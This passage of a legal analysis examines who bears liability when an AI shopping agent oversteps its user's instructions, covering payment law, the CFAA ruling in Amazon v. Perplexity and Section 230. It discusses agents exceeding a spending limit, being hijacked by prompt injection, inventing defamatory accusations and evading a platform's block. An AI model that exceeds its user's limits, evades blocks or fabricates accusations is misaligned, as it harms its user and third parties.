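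The majority's ruling on mistake is worse for Ana. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. The majority held that this was not a mistake about a term of the contract, such as the price, and so did not undo the contract at common law. Ana's belief that her agent would stay within the limit looks similar. She can answer that the programs in *Quoine* placed their orders as programmed, whereas hers did not follow an instruction.

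### When the seller's software makes the promise

Sellers use agents too, and customers may rely on what those agents say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of about C$1,640, applied for the discount and did not get it.

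The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not find that the chatbot had made a binding contract for the lower fare. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada offered no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. An airline with evidence of careful testing might have done better. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it.

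The case matters for Ana if the shop's support agent told her shopping agent that she could return the machine within 30 days, and the shop now refuses. Moffatt read the chatbot's answer personally, but Ana was asleep, so a court would have to accept her agent's reliance on what it was told as her own. That is easy to accept if the agent is treated as her tool, and a shop that holds Ana to her agent's order would struggle to object.

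### When a payment counts as unauthorised

The rules a bank uses to decide whether to refund a payment differ from those a court uses to decide whether there was a contract. Ana could get a refund from her bank and still owe the shop, or have good grounds to cancel the sale and still be refused a refund by her bank.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If Ana reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft, she loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if she waits longer, and she can lose more if she takes over 60 days to report unauthorised transfers that appear on a statement. The bank has the burden of proving that a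 transfer was authorised.

The definition has an exception that matters for AI agents. If a consumer gives another person the card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers are not unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, which implements the statute, the consumer is fully liable for what that person spends, even if the person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond the permission given.

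Ana's agent is not a person, so her bank can say either that she made the payment herself with a tool or that the agent provider made it with card details she supplied, and she loses in both cases. The bank will also count the coffee machine she received as a benefit to her. Telling the bank in the morning that the agent may no longer pay protects her only against later charges.

The harder case is a criminal who uses prompt injection to make the agent pay for something that never arrives. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. But a consumer who is tricked into sending money has initiated the transfer, and the statute generally does not protect her. A hijacked agent falls between these cases. The criminal never obtained Ana's card details, yet Ana did not choose the payment or get anything for it. The better view is that the criminal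 initiated the transfer, using her software without her authority. A bank that treats the agent as Ana's tool will say that she was tricked into paying and that the statute does not protect her.

The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A use is authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so agency law applies here too. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the cardholder had authorised the use and owed the whole amount. If a judge treats an AI agent like the associate, Ana's private limit of $200 will not help her either.

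If she has a defence against the shop, such as mistake or fraud, and used a credit card, she can still often raise that defence against the card issuer for any part of the price she has not yet paid. A debit card does not give her this right. She must first try to settle with the shop. The purchase must exceed $50 and, in most cases, have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address, which is awkward to apply to an online order. Because this right gives her no new grounds to cancel, it is most useful in the hidden-text case, where she already has them.

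### Payment consent in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with her bank. If she did not, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used her card does not necessarily prove she consented. Unlike American law, PSD2 has no general exception for people to whom the payer gave her card. But she must take reasonable steps to keep her security details safe, and she may have to bear the whole loss if she fails to do so intentionally or through gross negligence.

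The larger practical difference comes before the payment. For most online payments the bank must apply strong customer authentication by checking two independent things, such as a password and possession of a phone. The approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. In Ana's case, her phone would show a request to pay the coffee shop the equivalent of $900, and the purchase would wait until she woke up and could refuse it. If she approved it half asleep, the payment would be authorised. If she had given the agent access to her codes so it could approve payments itself, the bank would accuse her of gross negligence.

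Exemptions cover, for example, small payments and shops on a customer's trusted list. A shop can also charge a stored card later without a fresh check if the customer authenticated the original arrangement. For some of these payments, PSD2 gives the payer eight weeks to ask for a refund. She must show that her authorisation did not state an exact amount and that the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected, given her past spending and the circumstances. An agent with an open-ended arrangement to buy supplies could easily produce such a charge. The test depends on what Ana could reasonably have expected and does not require the shop to have known that the charge was unexpected, so it protects her better than article 8 of the UN model law.

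### Signed mandates and the card networks

Ana has difficulty in most of these disputes because nobody else knew about her limit. Several companies have designed ways to send the limit with the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are records that the user signs with a cryptographic key. Anyone who checks the signature can tell which key made it and whether someone has altered the record since.

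If the user is present, she signs a mandate for the exact basket and price. If she will be away, she signs a mandate in advance describing what the agent may buy, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Ana's mandate would specify a coffee machine for under $200. The card network and the bank receive a separate mandate indicating that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

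With such a mandate, the $900 order would contradict a document that the shop could check before accepting it. If the shop accepted the order anyway, it would struggle to deny that it should have known of the mistake, which is what both the American law of mistake and article 8 require. Section 10 of UETA might also help Ana. If two parties agree to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party is not bound by an error that the procedure would have caught. Ana could argue that checking mandates is such a procedure. No court has had to decide this, and the shop would reply that the section covers errors in transmission, not bad choices by her software.

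A mandate can also count against her. Software may turn her sentence into the formal conditions, and if it writes $2,000 where she typed $200, she may sign without noticing. The shop would then hold signed evidence that she allowed the purchase. Europe's planned digital identity wallets raise the same issue. Rida describes a wallet certificate that would show a merchant that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. The certificate would be good proof of the limit only if someone had entered it correctly.

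Mandates improve the evidence but don't determine who pays. For card purchases, that depends largely on the card networks' dispute rules, which let the cardholder's bank take a payment back from the merchant's bank (a chargeback). The merchant usually bears the loss from online card fraud, but if it had the cardholder authenticated, the loss generally moves to the cardholder's bank.

Visa and Mastercard both announced payment programmes for AI agents in April 2025. The programmes replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can link to a particular agent and limit to certain uses. Neither launch included a new rule on who bears the loss when an agent spends more than its user allowed. Under the ordinary rules, Ana's claim is weak. She supplied the card, so the purchase was not fraud in the usual sense, and the machine arrived as described. A token with a $200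 ceiling would have protected her better than any dispute right, because the network could have declined the charge.

### If the shop will not refund her

Ana's best chance may be the shop's returns policy. American law gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase just because they changed their minds, so a shop that sold the machine fairly can usually refuse. In the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. The UK has a similar rule. A buyer with this right can return a coffee machine without arguing about the agent's authority, but the right has exceptions, including hotel rooms and event tickets for a fixed date.

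An American buyer will therefore probably bear the loss at first, whether she paid by debit or credit card, if the coffee machine is an ordinary $900 model and the shop knew nothing of her limit. She could then claim against the agent provider for supplying a product that ignored a clear instruction. Even if the provider's terms leave room for that claim, she would have to prove what she lost. If she can resell the machine for $600, her loss is $300, and few people will sue a software company over that amount.

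## Access to websites and accounts: who enters, and with whose permission

Besides overspending, Ana's agent shopped on a site whose terms ban AI agents. The shop could blame Ana, who has an account there, but it would probably rather sue one software company than thousands of its own customers. In the United States, the obvious statute to sue under is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s. Breaking it is a crime, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 in a year because of a violation can also sue.

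The relevant part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds their authorized access, and obtains information from it. A court therefore has to decide who accessed the computer and whether that person had authorization. Judges have argued about authorization for decades, but Wu points out that they have rarely had to ask who accessed the computer. It was usually the person at the keyboard. In Ana's case, a company's model was choosing which links to click while she slept.

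### Authorization before AI agents

The Supreme Court's leading case on the CFAA is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department's policy forbade searches of that kind. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it. Van Buren could enter the database, so his reason for entering did not matter. If the reason mattered, the Court warned, the statute would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

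In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password check, or can also be a clause in a contract or policy. If only technical barriers count, the shop's ban on AI agents is not a gate, and neither was the police department's policy.

Five years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which is much less favorable to companies that act for users. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting others, and its software sent messages through Facebook to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued, and the court held it liable for what it did after the letter arrived. Power's users had consented, but the court said Power also needed Facebook's permission because Facebook stored the data on its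 own servers.

The judges compared Power to a man whose friend lends him the key to a safe deposit box. If the man brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank throws him out, the key does not entitle him to return.

The two decisions are compatible if *Van Buren* is about what an authorised person may do and *Power Ventures* is about who is authorised. On that reading, the outcome depends on who entered the shop's website. If Ana did, she was authorised because her password worked, but if the company behind her agent did, the shop can refuse it permission by sending a letter.

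### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Amazon and Perplexity had disagreed about shopping agents before Perplexity released Comet. Amazon (2025) complained in a cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity had earlier placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which made returns hard for customers. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached a deal.

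Comet, by contrast, used the customer's own account. Only the customer's browser contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back the next step. The Ninth Circuit described this arrangement by quoting the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

Amazon's main objection was that Comet's agent "covertly poses as a human customer", as it put it in its complaint. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string, and Comet's was the same as that of Google's Chrome. Educated Guesswork replies that smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because many sites work badly with browsers they do not recognise.

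That explains why Comet might use Chrome's string in the first place, but not everything Amazon alleged. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. Perplexity denies that it knowingly changed the string to escape the block. If Amazon is right, the episode looks much like *Power Ventures*, where the company also knew it was unwelcome.

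Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would keep Comet's assistant out of the store while the case continued.

### The injunction of March 2026

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in Northern California granted the injunction, though she had indicated at a hearing that the case was close. In a short order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Power Ventures* for the rule that the user's permission is not enough once the platform has refused. Amazon met the $5,000 threshold easily, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

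Chesney gave Perplexity a week to ask the appeals court to pause the order, and the court did so just before it would have taken effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

When three judges heard the appeal in June, they spent much of the time on who was doing the shopping. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much depended on the right analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user cannot be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer.

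### How the Ninth Circuit reversed

The court vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Writing for all three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) first explained why neither side's preferred precedent settled the matter. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorization. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 trial court decision about a browser extension that copied what users saw on Facebook as they browsed. That extension collected data passively, whereas Comet's assistant chooses pages and presses buttons.

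Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity could have accessed them only through the assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person, which in law includes a company. The assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the "whoever" in the statute, but Perplexity could be if it used the assistant to get in.

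To decide whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, the court turned to *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (full text on FindLaw), the court concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entry by Perplexity.

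The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in a civil suit too, because the same words define the crime. The judges added that, under Amazon's reading, customers could be aiding a crime by Perplexity when they send it into the store. The court doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with Comet.

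Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason. The judges also thought the other considerations weighed against an injunction. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), they found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because customers who got a worse deal through the assistant would blame the assistant. They also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

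### Can two people access a computer at once?

The conclusion that the user accesses Amazon is plainly right, but it does not rule out that Perplexity accesses it too. Two people can enter a building or operate a tool together. Amazon's lawyer had argued only that the user was not acting alone. In response, the court pointed to who communicates with Amazon's servers, but it did not explain why the party choosing each click has no part in the entry.

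This gap is most obvious in the California claim. The CDAFA also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers determine which button the browser should press, and the browser presses it. That seems to count as causing input to Amazon's computers. The judges said that the inquiry still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and they identified that person as the user. But Ana's sentence and Perplexity's instruction both cause the same click.

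Amazon's severed-connection test has problems as well. Educated Guesswork points out that Perplexity runs its model on its own servers for commercial reasons and could ship a smaller one inside the browser. There would then be no connection to cut, but Amazon would object just as much. The test also treats too many parties as having accessed an account. An online password manager stops working when its maker's servers fail, but few people would say that the maker has entered its customers' bank accounts.

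The rule of lenity is the best support for the result. "Access" can reasonably be read either way, and the court had grounds to prefer the reading that does not make ordering groceries a crime. But the same reasoning makes the user the accessor, so she would be the first to face liability if the access turns out to be unauthorised. The court did not decide whether it was authorised.

Ana faces little risk under the CFAA because she has a valid account and only the shop's terms forbid the agent. Even in *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit said that breaking a website's terms of use does not, without more, violate the statute. Her position would be worse if the shop closed her account and the agent opened another in a false name. The hardest case is in between, where her password still works but the agent evades software the shop installed to stop it. Wu calls such a block "a terms-of-service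 limit dressed in code" because it targets her choice of tool, not her. A judge could just as well call it a gate, and *Van Buren* does not settle which description is right.

### After the ruling

The court limited its decision to the facts before it. It said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. It also left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity controls the assistant in a way that means Perplexity itself enters Amazon's servers.

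Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on September 10.

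The case then went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation could still matter to the hacking claim, because the appeal depended on a factual record in which Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Evidence that they do would reopen the question of who entered.

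### An agent on the company's own servers

The ruling would be harder to apply to a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses from a virtual computer that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI's machine sends the request to the shop, so the fact that most helped Perplexity is missing. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that the result may differ if the agent contacts a website directly.

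If a court held that OpenAI was the accessor, it would then have to decide whether the access was authorized, and *Power Ventures* is still the law on that question in the Ninth Circuit. The shop could make every later visit unauthorized by sending one letter, whatever OpenAI's users had agreed to. Ana might again count as an accomplice, since she would be sending a company somewhere it was forbidden to go. Whether she was close to a federal crime would depend on which of two nearly identical products she had installed.

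A court could avoid this by treating the virtual computer as Ana's tool as well. Businesses routinely rent computers in data centres, and people don't generally think the data centre's owner visits every website those computers contact. The reply is that those customers decide what their computers do, whereas OpenAI supplies both the computer and the model that determines what it does. That objection is about control, a question the Ninth Circuit left for another case, and the computer's location adds little to it.

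Location can also make a company's visit look like an ordinary user's. Educated Guesswork describes companies that install software on people's computers and relay the companies' own web traffic through it. The shop receives a request from an ordinary home, but most engineers would say that the company is the visitor. An agent provider could do something similar, because the harness on Ana's laptop will carry out any tool call it receives, including one the provider wrote itself that has nothing to do with Ana's request.

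### Whose errand is it?

Wu wants courts to ask whose task the agent is carrying out instead of where it runs. Courts would presume that an agent carrying out a user's task shares her authorization. A platform could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own interests. For example, if Perplexity used Ana's session to copy Amazon's product catalogue for a business of its own, Perplexity itself would be accessing the site and would need Amazon's permission.

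Wu borrows the idea partly from wiretap law. California prohibits outsiders from secretly listening in on a conversation, but a party to the conversation does not break that rule by recording it. Courts have therefore had to decide whether a software company that records a website's conversations with its visitors counts as an outsider. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a trial judge held that such a company was "an extension" of the website it worked for, like a tape recorder, because it did not use the data for its own purposes.

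Other judges have since been stricter. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), Judge Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, described the split and adopted a capability test, which treats a company as an outsider if it could use the recordings for itself, whether or not it does. Wu mentions this disagreement only in a footnote, but it matters a great deal for AI agents. Perplexity receives screenshots of its users' Amazon pages and could presumably use them for itself. Under the *Noom* approach, it remains an extension of the user until someone shows that it has used them that way. Hardly any agent that relies on a company's servers would count as an extension of the user under the capability test.

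Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision. Rimini supported businesses that used Oracle's software and downloaded Oracle's support files for them with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The court held that this did not violate the California statute, because Rimini was allowed to take the files and had only used a forbidden method. In Wu's view, an agent is likewise just a forbidden method of doing something Ana may do. Amazon would answer that it objected to more than the method. Before Comet's release, it had told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store at all, which is closer to what Facebook told Power.

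Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, had already reached a similar position on password sharing in his 2016 article *Norms of Computer Trespass*, which Wu quotes. In Kerr's view, an account gives rights to its holder and the holder's agents, but someone who borrows the login is authorised only while acting for the holder. Ben could log in to Ana's account to buy her coffee machine, but not to look through her past orders out of curiosity. Kerr's rule is narrower than Power's consent defence, because it depends on the purpose of each visit.

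The errand test is better than the location test because it gives the same answer for Comet and ChatGPT agent. But one visit can serve both the user and the provider. If the agent buys Ana's machine from a seller that pays the provider a commission, the purchase is Ana's errand, but the choice of seller is partly the provider's. It is unclear under Wu's rule whether that is enough to make the visit the provider's errand too. The rule also doesn't cover a visit that serves neither of them, such as one a criminal causes through prompt injection. The platform also has to prove whose errand it was without having seen the user's instruction. Wu expects platforms to examine the traffic on their own servers and obtain the rest of the evidence from the provider in litigation, which is realistic for Amazon but much less so for a small shop.

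### Ticketmaster's older case

Courts faced a similar problem long before AI agents. In comments attached to McCarthy's post on the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that helped brokers buy scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, which are unclear, RMG gave the software to its customers, and the customers ran it themselves. RMG also kept helping them, for instance by routing their requests through a range of internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

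Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon*, the brokers might have been the only ones accessing Ticketmaster's site, and Ticketmaster would have had to pursue them. Goldman is unsure whether the older case conflicts with the new one or suggests that Amazon should win on other grounds. He expects courts to look closely at what a software company does to help its users, and to treat the company as the actor once its help passes a threshold that is still unclear. That approach would reconcile the two cases but also produce inconsistent results and expensive lawsuits.

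The facts of the cases differ a little more than this suggests. If Goldman's account is right, the requests came from RMG's own addresses, so even a judge who considered only which machine contacted Ticketmaster could have called RMG an accessor. Comet has no such relay. The alleged update that got past Amazon's barrier does make the two companies look alike, but that conduct doesn't matter under the Ninth Circuit's approach to access.

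### Should a platform have a veto?

Amazon has a stronger case for a veto over agents than for relying on the statute it chose. It owns the servers and has to deal with the customers when something goes wrong. An agent inside a customer's account can see her address and order history and spend her money. Outsiders can hijack such an agent through prompt injection, and Amazon cannot watch for that if it does not know which visitors are agents. It also cannot rely on each agent's developer to have taken care. Amazon said in its petition that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents that go wrong.

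In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents like Muse to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also said that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

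The comparison with restaurants leaves out that Ana already has an Amazon account and that her agent asks for nothing she could not ask for herself. Amazon also has a financial reason to want her to browse the site herself, because it sells places in its search results to advertisers and an agent can ignore those ads. Educated Guesswork warns that a site could use the same veto against a browser with a built-in ad blocker.

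Civil-liberties groups sided with Perplexity. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supported reversing the injunction in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). According to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the brief asked the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of both statutes. EFF welcomed the Ninth Circuit's decision as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of a law that courts do not usually read that way.

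Amazon has a good argument for making agents identify themselves, since it is hard to secure a system against visitors that disguise what they are. The argument for excluding agents altogether is weaker, and neither argument justifies letting a company determine, by sending a letter, whether someone has committed a federal crime.

### What platforms can still do

The ruling took away one way for Amazon to keep agents out but left several others. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Those terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who send agents against its wishes, though Wu found no sign in the record that it had closed the account of anyone using Comet. Amazon would lose customers by closing accounts, which may explain why it preferred to sue Perplexity.

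A website can still use a contract claim to get much of what it fails to get under the hacking statute, the CFAA. hiQ Labs copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying public pages probably did not violate the CFAA. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying the pages and using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

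Amazon may find it harder to sue for breach of contract. Its customers accepted its terms, but it would have to show that Perplexity did too, or bring another claim, such as that Perplexity encouraged customers to break their contracts. Ropes & Gray also mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels as possible claims. Trespass to chattels is an old tort of interfering with someone's property that courts have extended to computer systems.

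Technical blocks are faster than lawsuits. According to Constantin, Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, Meta refused, and by that Sunday evening Amazon was blocking the agent. Users saw a notice saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Blocks do not always last, as Comet's alleged update shows, but a company that evades one gives the platform better evidence for its next complaint.

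### Both permissions, or only the user's

Chinese courts have ruled more along the lines of *Power Ventures*, though mostly under competition law. The best-known case is *Weibo v. Maimai*. Maimai, a professional networking app, had taken data about users of the social network Weibo, partly through an interface that Weibo offered to other developers. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against Maimai and set out what lawyers call triple authorization. The user must first let the platform collect the data, the platform must then agree to share it, and the user must also agree to the other company's use of it. By that standard, a company that took Ana's data from the shop would need the shop's permission as well as hers.

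The case concerned a rival collecting data, so a court might be more lenient toward a shopping agent acting for a user. Platforms have not waited for courts to decide. In December 2025 ByteDance previewed a phone assistant, Doubao, that could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping it. Some users then had trouble logging in to WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and ByteDance disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

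In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed the opposite rule. His AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) would require covered platforms to admit agents that their users have authorised. The bill goes well beyond the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which removed one claim against the developer but left Amazon free to block any agent it chose. If the bill became law and covered Amazon, the company could no longer block an agent just because it prefers customers to do their own shopping.

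A duty like this would work only if a platform could check that the user had authorised the agent. A signed mandate like the one Google designed for payments could serve as evidence, but an agent that presents itself as Chrome gives the platform nothing to check.

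## Messages and posts: who is the speaker, and when Section 230 applies

Ana's agent sent emails from her account that falsely accused the seller of selling used machines as new, so the seller has no complaint about unauthorized access. Its natural claim is defamation, the tort of telling others something false that damages a person's or business's reputation. The seller would also have to prove fault, which usually means at least carelessness about whether the statement was true.

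At common law, a person who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who invented it. American law largely drops that rule online. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress passed it in 1996, partly to undo a ruling that had penalised a service for moderating its message boards. If a customer libels a seller on Facebook, the seller can sue the customer but not Facebook. When an AI agent writes the message, a court has to decide whether someone other than the defendant provided the information.

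### The wording of the statute

A defendant who relies on Section 230(c)(1) has to prove three things, one of which is that it is a provider or user of an "interactive computer service". The term broadly means a service that lets multiple users reach a server. The statutory definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, includes companies that supply software to "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". An agent that runs on its provider's servers fits easily. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raises a doubt about models that run entirely on the user's device, because nobody reaches a server through the product. Ana qualifies as a user.

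In Section 230, the word "digest" only helps to define who may ask for protection. A company can meet that definition and still be liable for its own content. A newspaper's website is an interactive computer service, for example, but the newspaper is liable for its own articles. People who want Section 230 to cover AI argue that if Congress expected software to digest content, a company should not lose its protection because its software writes summaries. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that software which writes poems or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

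The claim must also treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. Courts read this requirement broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online*, which the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* describes as influential, an appeals court barred lawsuits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as "whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content". Relabeling a claim rarely avoids Section 230. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), Rohingya plaintiffs argued that Facebook's design had encouraged posts that incited violence against them in Myanmar, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims. But a claim by a shop for its $900, or by a company whose database Ana's agent broke into, does not treat anyone as a publisher. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it would not block an intellectual property claim over the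 repair manual the agent copied.

Most disputes about AI concern the remaining element, that the information must come from "another information content provider". The statute defines one as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. One message can therefore have several content providers, and none of them can use Section 230 to escape liability for the part they created.

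### Material contribution and neutral tools

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site helps to develop unlawful content only if it "contributes materially" to what allegedly makes the content unlawful. This is narrower than the literal meaning of "development" in part, which would include correcting a typing error. The site required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them by their preferences. The court held that the site contributed materially by making these questions compulsory, but not by providing a blank box where users could write whatever they liked.

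The judges gave an example that fits AI agents well. An editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message keeps Section 230 protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because that edit makes the message libellous.

The same decision protects companies that offer neutral tools, such as a general search engine that somebody uses to look for a white roommate. Other appeals courts have reached similar results in different words. Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023) explain in *Authorbots* that the Tenth Circuit asks whether the company "specifically encourages" what is offensive about the content. They also point out that Roommates.com won in the end because the housing statute did not apply to people choosing someone to share their home. A plaintiff who defeats a Section 230 defence still has to prove the rest of the case.

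### Four messages from Ana's agent

Suppose that the accusation against the seller is false each time, and that only its origin changes.

| Message | Content provider | Protection for the developer | Protection for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's accusation, forwarded unchanged | Ana | Yes | No |
| Ana's complaint, rewritten | Ana, and also the developer if the rewrite adds the damaging part | Only if the damaging part was already hers | Not for what she wrote |
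| An accusation the agent invented | Probably the developer | Probably not | Arguably |
| A stranger's post, passed on | The stranger | Yes | Yes |

If Ana dictates the accusation and the agent sends it word for word, the agent does what any email program does. Under *Zeran*, the developer would keep its protection even if the seller had complained to it about the email.

Liability is harder to assign when the agent rewrites the user's words. Suppose Ana typed, "The box had been opened, so I wonder if they sell returns." If the agent tidied the sentence and sent it, its developer has a good defence. If the agent wrote that the seller passes off used machines as new, it turned her suspicion into an accusation, much as the editor changed the meaning by deleting "not". Bambauer and Surdeanu find that most precedents treat restating or summarising as ordinary publisher's work, as long as the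 meaning stays the same. But a rewrite can keep Ana's accusation and add a false detail, such as a claim that dozens of buyers have complained. A court would then have to assess the email claim by claim, and Ana could be liable for some sentences and the developer for others.

When the agent invents the whole accusation, even Bambauer and Surdeanu, who want Section 230 to cover ChatGPT, accept that the software is probably the content provider. Since software is not a legal person, the provider has to be a company. If one company trained the model and another built the agent, each will say the words came from the other's product, though the statute's phrase "in whole or in part" allows a court to hold both responsible.

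Section 230 protects users as well as providers, so if the developer created the accusation, Ana can argue that she only used a service that transmitted someone else's words. The developer will reply that the agent was her tool, as it is in contract law, and that a tool's words belong to the person using it. If one judge accepted Ana's argument and another accepted the developer's, the seller would have nobody to sue. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* quotes a related warning from the law professor Eugene Volokh that protecting AI companies against libel claims would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person".

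Ana has the stronger argument, because she gave the agent an errand unrelated to writing to customers, and it is hard to call that creating or developing the accusation. Even without Section 230, the seller would struggle to show that she was careless about the truth of a sentence she had never seen. The developer is therefore the more realistic defendant. Bambauer and Surdeanu doubt that anyone can prove the developer was at fault either, since software has no mind for a court to judge careless. But a court can instead consider how carefully the company built and tested the product, as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot.

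The closest real event to Ana's case is the coding agent's article attacking an open-source maintainer. That agent's operator is in a weaker position than Ana, because giving an agent wide freedom to post in public makes an attack on somebody easier to foresee. Any website that only hosted the article has the ordinary Section 230 defence.

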